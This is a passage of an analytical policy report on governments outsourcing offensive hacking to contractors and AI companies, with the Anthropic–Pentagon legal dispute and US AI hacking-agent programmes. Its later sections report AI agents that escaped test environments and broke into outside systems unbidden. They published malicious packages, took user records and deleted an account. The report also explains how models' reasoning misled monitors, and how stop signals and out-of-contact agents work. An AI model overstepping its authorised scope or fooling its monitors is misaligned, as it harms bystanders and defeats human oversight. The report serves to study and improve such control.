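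Deibert sees cases like this as part of a wider counterintelligence problem, in which contractors give hostile services more ways to discover a government's operations. An intruder who gets into one firm may learn about all its clients. In 2015 hackers published the internal data of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker, including client emails, contract details and the addresses of surveillance servers. The i-Soon leak exposed target lists as well. The Citizen Lab has identified government clients of several spyware firms without breaking in, by mapping the firms' servers, and a well-funded intelligence service could presumably do better.

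Governments that share a supplier risk exposing their operations to each other, because any client can study how the hacking product works and then look for others using it. The supplier may also be able to see what its clients are doing. Intellexa kept access to government customers' systems through TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-support program. This kind of access could help a responsible company detect abuse, but it also lets anyone who bribes an employee or hacks the company see its clients' investigations. A state that wants its suppliers to prevent misuse has to accept some of this risk.

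A government could insist that a firm work only for it, but Deibert thinks most companies would still seek other clients to grow. Exclusivity also does not stop a dishonest insider, as the Trenchant case showed, though it would reduce the number of foreign agencies with a legitimate reason to work closely with the firm.

Uren replies that governments need these companies anyway. The National Security Agency (NSA) wants exploits it can use quietly for years, and is reluctant to share them with the FBI, which may have to explain its methods in court. Many smaller agencies cannot build their own exploits. Uren therefore expects governments to tighten personnel security rather than give up private suppliers.

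This argument is persuasive for exploits but less so for whole operations. A supplier can build an exploit without knowing where the client will use it. A company that carries out operations has to know the targets, so one breach can expose the government's plans along with its tools.

### Agencies leak and overreach too

Thefts from government agencies have had worse known consequences than the Trenchant theft. In 2017, thieves released EternalBlue, a Windows exploit developed by the NSA, which then helped North Korea's WannaCry attack and the Russia-linked NotPetya attack spread around the world. The same year, WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools, and a jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA employee, of stealing them.

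It is not always clear whether a leak should count against an agency or a contractor. *Mind The Gap* (2024) lists Edward Snowden and Harold Martin among insider cases. Both took documents from the NSA, where they had worked as contractors. They were inside government operations, an arrangement that supporters of outsourcing often present as safer. Uren concedes that secrets are probably less likely to leak from intelligence agencies, but no public count shows how large the difference is.

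NotPetya also suggests that officials do not necessarily control an attack better than contractors do. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over it and other operations. The malicious code entered through Ukrainian accounting software, then spread to companies in many countries and disrupted American hospitals, damage that can be explained without a contractor's profit motive.

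### Would closer control help?

Most of these cases came to light because something failed. A company that hacked only approved targets and kept its secrets would give journalists and prosecutors little to find. Investigators are also selective. American prosecutors concentrate on hackers who work for rival states, and the Citizen Lab examines the phones of activists and journalists. The known cases therefore prove that particular faults occur, but not how common they are among contractors.

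The bias is probably smaller for i-Soon. Its leaked files cover several years of ordinary business as well as scandals, so they are better evidence of what was normal at the firm. BfV thinks the findings probably apply to other Chinese companies, because i-Soon was only a medium-sized firm with many competitors. The findings apply less directly to a company that needs written permission for each operation and earns a fixed fee.

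Trenchant worked under stricter rules than i-Soon. One of its managers betrayed it, but there is no public evidence that the firm chose its own targets or broke into systems to sell what it found, as i-Soon did. That may be because Trenchant mainly sold exploits and had fewer opportunities, but the comparison still suggests that strict contracts do more to restrain a company's business than to stop a determined insider.

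Some former American intelligence staff hacked for the United Arab Emirates under two sets of rules. They first worked through CyberPoint, a Maryland company, under an agreement approved by the US government that forbade targeting Americans. Around 2016 the Emirati government moved the work to DarkMatter, a local firm, and several of the Americans moved too. DarkMatter reportedly went on to target US citizens and officials. In 2021 three former managers admitted providing hacking services without the required American licence, and agreed to pay about $1.7 million in a deal that let them avoid trial.

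The American rules seem to have protected Americans, but they did less for everyone else. Reuters reported in 2019 that the team, while working through CyberPoint, had already spied on foreign critics of the Emirati government. The 2026 memorandum likewise protects Americans more explicitly than foreign bystanders.

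## What AI companies supply, and how far a state comes to depend on them

i-Soon sold its hackers' work, and Trenchant sold exploits. An AI company can sell software that does part of both jobs, in as many operations at once as the customer has computers to run. The US government now buys from companies that train general models and from companies that build hacking agents on top of them. It is much less clear whether any AI company has run missions against real targets itself.

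### Models for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The products will run at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's grades for secret and more sensitive systems. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) describes the focus as "streamlining data synthesis", but a general model on a classified network could also help military hackers. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) notes that officials did not disclose the contracts' value or which models would run first.

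More is public about Anthropic because its lawsuit against the government put its dealings with the Pentagon on the record. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes them. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had its own version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms for military users expressly permitted offensive cyber operations, although the order does not establish that the military used Claude for them.

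Unnamed Politico sources, cited by ForkLog, describe a joint initiative of Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) to work out how the Pentagon can safely use leading models, including on its most secret systems. The May agreements, by contrast, were announced publicly.

### Twenty and the hacking agents

The start-up Twenty is the best-documented builder of hacking agents for the US military. According to federal contracting records cited in Forbes' *The Pentagon Is Spending Millions On AI Hackers*, Twenty signed a $12.6 million contract with Cyber Command in the summer of 2025 and also had a $240,000 research contract with the Navy. The $12.6 million is a ceiling, so the government may have paid much less.

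Twenty's website advertised tools that turn slow manual hacking into operations against many targets at once, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Multi-threaded Hacking* (2025). Its job adverts sought engineers to manage groups of AI agents, and other staff to create convincing false identities for infiltrating online communities. The adverts are good evidence of what Twenty wanted to build, but not of how well it works. An older contractor, Two Six Technologies, began automating attacks before Twenty did. It had spent several years on a system called IKE, which can decide to launch an attack when the odds of success are high.

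Investors valued Twenty at $1 billion in June 2026, evidently expecting demand to grow. Its chief executive told Axios that month that its founders wanted "to industrialize cyber warfare" (*Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion*, 2026). Twenty has not disclosed whose AI it uses. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that the $138 million it had raised by June would not pay for the hardware to train a leading model, so it probably builds on other companies' models. In July 2026, Startup Kit's *The Pentagon Is Using This $1.2 Billion Startup’s AI To Automate Cyberwarfare* named Anthropic and OpenAI as the suppliers.

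According to the same report, Twenty uses those models to "run hacking campaigns" for the Pentagon, which would make the company an operator. Bloomberg Government had described the company more cautiously, as helping military hackers automate their work. Twenty's own announcement, *America's First VC-Backed Cyber Warfare Startup Raises Additional $30M from Khosla Ventures*, promises "human judgment at the center", which could mean the judgment of officials or of Twenty's employees.

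### Mythos at the NSA

In April 2026, two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own. The sources did not make clear what the NSA was using it for. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) adds that other organisations with access mostly used it to search their own systems for weaknesses.

In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, says that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, and that Mythos could be used to break into networks in China or Iran. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, adds that the engineers were building custom applications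 with NSA officials. Many outlets repeated the story, but all of them relied on the Financial Times, whose sources were "people familiar with the arrangement", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

The report is plausible, since Anthropic's military terms already allowed such work. The NSA also had a good reason to want the model. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that, during a joint test with intelligence agencies, Mythos had found weaknesses in highly secure US government systems within hours. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes a senator's stronger claim that the model "broke into" almost all of the classified systems. The official cautioned that finding a weakness is not the same as exploiting it.

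That test was defensive, as is the cyber work Anthropic (2026) describes publicly, such as protecting power grids and scanning open-source software. It is unclear whether the engineers at the NSA take part in live operations. If they only adapt the model, Anthropic is acting as a developer and agent builder, but if they help direct attacks, they are company staff working under official command, like the contractors at step 3 of the delegation scale.

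### Hackers who use AI firms without permission

The publicly known cases involving China look different. The China-linked groups that used Claude in 2025 did so against Anthropic's wishes. In August 2026 Taiwan said it had suffered an AI-assisted attack and that it suspected China-linked hackers. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the Israeli company Dream concluded that AI agents had explored government systems, stolen data and then moved on to the government's IT suppliers, using scaffolding that anyone can download. In September *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) described an Anthropic report on hostile users abroad who had got around the company's safeguards.

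None of these cases shows a Chinese AI developer selling hacking agents to the state the way i-Soon sold the services of its hackers. This is only weak evidence that no developer does so, because outsiders learned about i-Soon's business only from a leak. Chinese agencies would not need American models, since Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) found that Chinese models already have meaningful offensive abilities. Booz Allen has an interest in that finding, because it is a large US government contractor and its report calls for faster American investment.

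### Where the dependence comes from

An agency that wants to break into well-defended networks needs one of the strongest models, and few companies have one. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 40 organisations. An agency that wanted Mythos's capabilities could get them only from Anthropic, which could refuse, set conditions or offer a weaker model.

How much control the developer keeps after the sale depends on where the model runs. On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect activity it considers harmful and sometimes block it. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during a hacking operation could alert the target or leave a system partly broken.

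According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts to a copy of its model on a classified network, and it cannot change that copy or shut it down. Its usage rules are only promises in a contract, and the model would keep working if the company and the military had a dispute.

The customer would still need the company for the next model. Anthropic has to train a replacement for Claude instead of updating it like ordinary software, and cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model before anyone may use it in operations. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, so an agency cut off from new versions could quickly fall behind its adversaries.

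Dependence deepens when contractors build products on a model. When the government turned against Anthropic, trade associations told the court that contractors were having to re-engineer products that contained Claude. But one Anthropic partner was able to move its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competing model within weeks.

Dependence should also be weaker for easier targets. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that researchers are increasingly concerned about cheaper models. A state that mainly wants to break into criminals' badly configured servers may soon have many suppliers. It could also use models that anyone can download, which no developer can take back.

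Governments have power over developers too. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An allied intelligence service that relied on Mythos would therefore depend on the US government as well as on Anthropic.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Offensive hacking was not in dispute.

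On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March.

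A supply chain risk label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The Pentagon relied on two laws to apply the label to Anthropic, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A military procurement law, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
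| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which Anthropic could disable or alter in the middle of a war. He also accused the company of wanting an approval role in operations. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans.

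Anthropic replied that it knew how its models fail and did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous killing. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The company said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a chance to respond. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. It argued instead that it did not trust the company, which might secretly train its own moral judgments into a model before deployment. The judge was unpersuaded, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March, the day the notice arrived, to say "we are very close here" on a contract. She added that the Pentagon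 was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court deferred far more to the Pentagon. At a May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough for the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two judges formed the majority in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

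The courts split partly because they were applying different laws. But the appeals court also found no breach of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, while Judge Lin found violations of free speech and due process. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

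The Pentagon's worry about hidden training is technically reasonable, because tests before deployment could miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The worry is therefore a poor reason to exclude one developer, though it does justify testing every developer's models more rigorously.

The September ruling also covers contractors' use of Claude in work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). If Twenty uses Claude for Cyber Command, it may have to switch to another model because of a dispute unrelated to hacking. The NSA's reported use of Mythos is harder to explain, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

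### Is a company's veto a safeguard?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the point more calmly. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military faces serious uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over a company's chief executive, who might refuse a mission because it could hurt sales abroad.

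This argument is strongest against the arrangement Michael described. An agency that had to telephone a company for permission would sometimes miss a brief opportunity while it waited, and the company would in effect decide which operations went ahead. A fixed rule that both sides know in advance is much less intrusive, because officials can plan around it or buy from someone else.

The Pentagon bought from other companies instead, announcing the agreements nine weeks after Anthropic's deadline passed. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. As long as rivals will sell a comparable model, a company's refusal is closer to an ordinary business decision than to a veto. It would become a veto if no rival could match that company's model.

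Some spyware companies kept serving governments that repeatedly spied on journalists. One argument for treating refusal as a safeguard is that a supplier willing to refuse might have prevented some of that abuse. Another is that developers know things about their models' failures that officials may not.

In offensive hacking, though, Anthropic's limits provide little protection. Neither of its two bans would stop an agency from disabling a server that a criminal gang shares with a foreign hospital. The company cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it has to trust the customer to follow its rules. If it refuses, a competitor can take the contract. The government's response has probably weakened the safeguard further, since trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

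Congress could settle the question better than either side could by writing limits into law, which would be public and apply to every supplier. Until it does, a usage rule that a company announces before the sale seems compatible with democratic control. Secretly changing a model's behavior would not be, because officials could not know what they were giving up.

### One model, many missions

The Pentagon already relies on a handful of suppliers. Five companies receive about a third of its annual contract spending, after mergers shrank an industry of more than 75 firms, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). One of Twenty's investors wants the company to become a "prime", or main contractor, for cyberwarfare. Defense One's *US push to counter hackers draws industry deeper into offensive cyber debate* likewise compares a company that builds hacking tools to a missile manufacturer,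 which leaves the decision to fire to the government.

A flaw in an AI model can affect more kinds of work than a defect in a missile factory, which may spoil a batch. An agency can use identical copies of one model to map a foreign network, break into a scammer's server and write the reports that officials read. If the model tends to report false successes, as in the 2025 campaign, the same error could appear in all of that work. Human hackers make mistakes too, but different people tend to make different ones, so a colleague is more likely to notice an error than a second copy of the model is, since the copy may miss the same things as the first.

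Faults can also recur across one developer's models. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Kelley (2026) notes in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* that each did so differently. An agency that replaced one of these models with another might therefore keep the same fault and find it harder to recognise. But a deployed model does not change by itself, so a tester who finds a fault in one copy can warn everyone who uses the same model.

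Theft of a model could do more damage than the theft of exploits did at Trenchant. A software maker can fix the flaw behind a stolen exploit once it learns of it, but a stolen model could keep finding new flaws, and its developer could not recall it. The thief could also study how the model moves through a network and write decoys that mislead it in every operation where an agency uses it. Adversaries can already begin this work with commercial versions of Claude, though Claude Gov may react differently.

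The obvious protection is to use models from several developers, which the May agreements make easier. This costs more, because the Pentagon has to test each model separately. It also leaves the state dependent on the scaffolding, the software that directs the models, which Booz Allen includes in the system whose risk matters. If Twenty's software directs both Claude and an OpenAI model, a flaw in that software will affect operations with either.

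## Whether anyone controls what the AI agent does

The 2026 memorandum requires an official to sign off an operation, but the official approves a plan, which the agent then carries out in thousands of small actions that the official never sees. A programme can be strict about authorisation and still have very little control over the agent, because control requires being able to see what the agent does next, correct it, and stop it before it does harm.

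In the hospital case, suppose the approval covers only the ransomware group's share of the rented computer. The agent tries to shut down that share and fails. It keeps trying other methods, and its ninth attempt restarts the whole computer, including the hospital's systems. Every attempt served the approved goal, but no official had considered restarting the whole computer. A human hacker could make the same mistake, but he would work more slowly and have more chances to check with someone before doing something drastic.

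The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also advises the public on computer security, treats approval and control separately. In its guidance, ASD (2026) tells organisations to set approval points for higher-risk activities and lists live monitoring, logs and a way to interrupt the agent as further measures.

### What one approval covers

Suppose an AI agent carries out an operation of 5,000 actions, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaving the approved scope, for example by touching a machine that the approval does not cover. If the actions are independent, the chance that all 5,000 stay in scope is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one out-of-scope action is about 39%. Over 20 such operations, or 100,000 actions, about ten will be out of scope on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99.9%. To reduce the risk to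 1% per operation, the chance per action would have to fall to about 1 in 500,000.

A person could check every action before the agent takes it. At 30 seconds each, checking 5,000 actions would take about 42 hours, more than a normal working week. The reviewer would also approve about 10,000 harmless actions for every bad one, and few people stay alert through that many.

Assuming that errors are independent, so that one makes the next neither more nor less likely, is unrealistic. An agent that mistakes the wrong machine for its target will probably take many more actions against it. If errors come in runs of 50 and the average rate stays the same, only about 1% of operations will go wrong, and the chance of at least one breach in 20 operations falls to about 18%. But each breach will then consist of 50 actions, which could amount to a full break-in.

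The error rate also depends on circumstances. An agent that hardly ever strays from its instructions while its task is going well may do so often once it gets stuck, so easy tests could badly understate the error rate in real operations. Errors may also be correlated across operations, because copies of one model can make the same mistake against similar targets.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

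Human operators directed the China-linked campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators authorised the campaign in roughly the memorandum's sense, approving each stage while software chose the actions within it.

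The operators had less control than this suggests, because much of what they knew came from the agents' own unreliable reports. If an operator approves the next stage because of a false report, the approval gives them very little control over the operation.

The campaign still succeeded against some targets. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army's cyber research institute, reports that the agents got into several networks at once despite their faulty reasoning. An error-prone agent may suit a spy who loses little from a failed attempt, but a government that has promised to leave bystanders alone needs a much more reliable one. Anthropic's public account omits how often the agents failed, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate their error rate.

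### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being told to. OpenAI reported the first case on 21 July, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. Its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. GovTechReview's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype among the models involved. The agents were trying to complete a benchmark test, and Just Security notes that OpenAI had taken steps to contain them.

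According to an expert comment in Scimex's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*, the danger developed through a sequence of actions, so a supervisor has to judge the whole sequence. A reviewer who checked each action separately might have approved most of them.

Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth and examined the causes. In all four, the model's exercise was to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

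| Model | What else went wrong | What the model did | How the session ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It misread signs that the internet was real | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into unrelated systems nearby | It recognised a real company and stopped attacking |
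| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Got into an outsider's machine and read personal information | It used up its computing allowance |

None of these sessions ended because a supervisor noticed the problem. They lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the longest included about 2,000 actions. At that pace, two people at a time could have checked every action as it happened. But one of the main reasons to use agents is that a company can run dozens at once, and human review becomes impractical at that scale.

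In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was a simulation. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions included a clear statement that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found that the models were reckless, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could harm someone.

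Reminders helped, but their effect faded quickly. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident from a point where the model was already misbehaving and inserted a message telling it to stay within the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the message. A written approval usually enters the agent's instructions at the start, thousands of actions before it might matter. A limit set that early might hold better than the reminders did, however, because the model would not yet be misbehaving.

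Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by treating the company as part of the exercise, even though it wrote that the company was real. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time, but 23% of the time when a notice on the company's system said that access was not permitted. A firm message from the operator stopped it completely. In all four runs of this exercise, the agent mistook the same company for the target. Assuming that errors are independent leaves out linked errors like these.

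Configuration errors do not explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government portal during a task unrelated to hacking. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that it was researching public healthcare costs when it reached non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the access occurred on 18 June and that OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September.

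The known damage was small. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that claim in late September. Neither side has found evidence that the model reached patients' records.

OpenAI's delay in revealing the breach caused much of the anger. Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also show delays and worries inside the Australian government.

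The memorandum requires the company to report a breach immediately after discovering it, but discovery can take months. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but staff did not find it until August, after an automated search of the records had missed it.

### How a directed operation differs from a test

These breaches were accidents, so they are imperfect evidence about an agent that a government sends against a real target. A directed operation should be safer in some respects. Its instructions would presumably state which systems are in scope, unlike those in any of Anthropic's four exercises. The agent would have less reason to treat the internet as a simulation, and its operators would expect it to affect real machines.

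Other protections would be weaker. Anthropic's public models come with filters against hacking, which would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic tested them on. But the filters react to offensive work in general, so an agency that wants such work has to do without them, as the testers did. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents, but an agent inside an isolated network cannot attack a foreign server.

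Operators can restrict which addresses an agent contacts directly, but that may not be enough. The internal research model reached the internet through the machines it was attacking, and a contractor's firewall cannot control what a criminal's server can reach. Defenders of a live target may also plant false information for the agent to find. Dotterrer and colleagues regard hidden instructions in the material an agent reads as the main unsolved security problem for such models.

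The internal model began attacking neighbouring machines after its target disappeared. Targets will often disappear in operations against criminals, who regularly abandon servers. An agent that keeps searching could misidentify a neighbouring machine as the gang's new server. ASD warns that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make unexpected actions more likely.

A simple measure may partly remedy this. In some replays, Anthropic gave the internal model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, and the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An operator could provide the same option, and the government could avoid paying companies on terms that discourage them from using it.

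### Agents that work out of contact

In a 2026 report, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined highly autonomous cyber-capable agents that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. The institute extrapolated from past rates of progress and estimated that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It made that estimate before the summer's disclosures, after which Just Security called some of the failures the report described "a present reality".

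The institute describes three ways to lose control of such an agent. The agent may pursue something other than its operator's aim, so that an attack on a military network spreads to civilian hospitals. An adversary may hijack it. Or several agents may each work as designed but together cause failures that none would have caused alone. The institute thinks early versions are unlikely to escape permanently, because they would have to find their own computing power and resist attempts to shut them down.

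Secrecy makes control harder. Messages between an agent and its operator help defenders find the agent, so the operator has a reason to cut contact. An operator who does so cannot see what the agent is doing or tell it to stop. The remaining safeguards have to be deployed with the agent. A second program could watch the first and shut it down if it behaves strangely, or the agent could respond to a hidden stop signal that only its operator knows. The signal has to work reliably for the operator, but an enemy who is looking for it must not be able to use it.

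The institute recommends setting automatic shutdown to err on the side of stopping, even if this ends some operations that would have succeeded. It also suggests that a president or minister should authorise high-risk operations, and that people should monitor any agent meant to destroy physical systems and be able to override it. It concedes that many of the technical measures are immature or untested, but prefers them to a ban because it doubts that states would agree to one.

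The US programme could avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and control by refusing to approve agents that work out of contact with their operators. Few criminal servers are defended well enough to justify leaving an agent out of contact for months. Espionage against a foreign military is a harder case, but the memorandum does not cover it.

### Safeguards for the US programme

Bearman, who works at the same institute, proposes eight minimum safeguards in Just Security for the American programme if it allows AI agents. The table compares them with what happened in 2026.

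| Proposed safeguard | When it applies | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test each AI system on realistic, secure networks | Before an operation | Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal faults this serious |
| Have senior officials certify the system and notify Congress | Before | None directly |
| Limit targets to those where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk | Before | None directly |
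| Monitor the agent in real time | During | Anthropic's newest live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents |
| Build in ways to constrain or stop the agent | During | Written reminders wore off within a few turns |
| Keep detailed logs that nobody can alter | During and after | Records let Anthropic reconstruct the incidents |
| Impose stronger penalties for negligence and breach of contract | After | None directly |
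| Report breaches of scope to Congress, and publicly where possible | After | Australia waited 84 days for notice |

Of the proposals, only real-time monitoring and the means to stop an agent provide control during an operation. Testing, certification and narrower targets improve the decision to approve the operation. They would also reduce how often an operator has to intervene, so they are worth having even if monitoring works well.

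Software could do the 42 hours of reading that a human reviewer cannot, but its reliability depends partly on what it reads. One of Anthropic's monitors, which examines records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But the monitor would probably have missed the internal model's break-ins if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. A good system would therefore check an agent's actions both with and without its explanations.

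False alarms also take time to handle. In the hypothetical operation, a monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of the 5,000 actions would interrupt the agent 50 times. At ten minutes per interruption, a person would need more than eight hours to deal with them all. A firm could manage this for one operation at a time, but with many agents running at once it would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

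### Are human hackers easier to control?

Supporters of AI agents can reply that human hackers make mistakes too. People get tired and panic, and i-Soon's staff broke into networks that no client had asked them to target. Dotterrer and colleagues suggest that agents may reduce the errors people make under stress. They also cite research suggesting that an AI system can sometimes act in the spirit of the laws of war without a person taking part in the decision.

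Agents can also leave much better records than human hackers do. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, then replayed important moments with altered evidence to see what changed the models' behaviour, which investigators cannot do with a human hacker.

Developers can use what they learn from one model to train the next. In a simulated exercise meant to provoke misconduct, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

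The replays are also evidence against the claim that agents are consistent. The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but when researchers ran it again from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An operator who had watched the original run would have trusted the model far too much. Dotterrer and colleagues also list inconsistency among the main weaknesses of offensive agents, though some of the test scores they rely on come from older models. Even a complete record can mislead, as Mythos 5's explanations initially did with both Anthropic's staff and its monitor.

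The argument that AI agents leave better records than human hackers is stronger than the argument that they act more consistently. Whether agents stay within their limits more often than people do is still an open question, because the agencies and firms that employ human hackers rarely publish their mistakes. A government could find out by giving human teams and agents the same tasks on a closed network and counting how often each goes out of scope. Some of the tasks would include missing targets and nearby systems that are off limits.

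## Accountability: who answers when an operation goes wrong

If an AI agent disables a foreign hospital's systems, the hospital will want compensation, its government will want to know whether to blame the United States, and members of Congress may ask why nobody told them. Different laws apply to each concern. International law determines whether the state is responsible. National courts decide whether victims can sue the company and whether prosecutors can charge its staff. Reporting duties and secrecy rules determine what a legislature or the public can find out.

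The answers also depend on what went wrong. In the hospital case, the directors of the US programme might have approved the wrong machine. The company might have gone beyond an approval that covered only the ransomware group's share of the computer. Or the agent might have restarted the whole computer without anyone at the company telling it to.

### When the state is responsible

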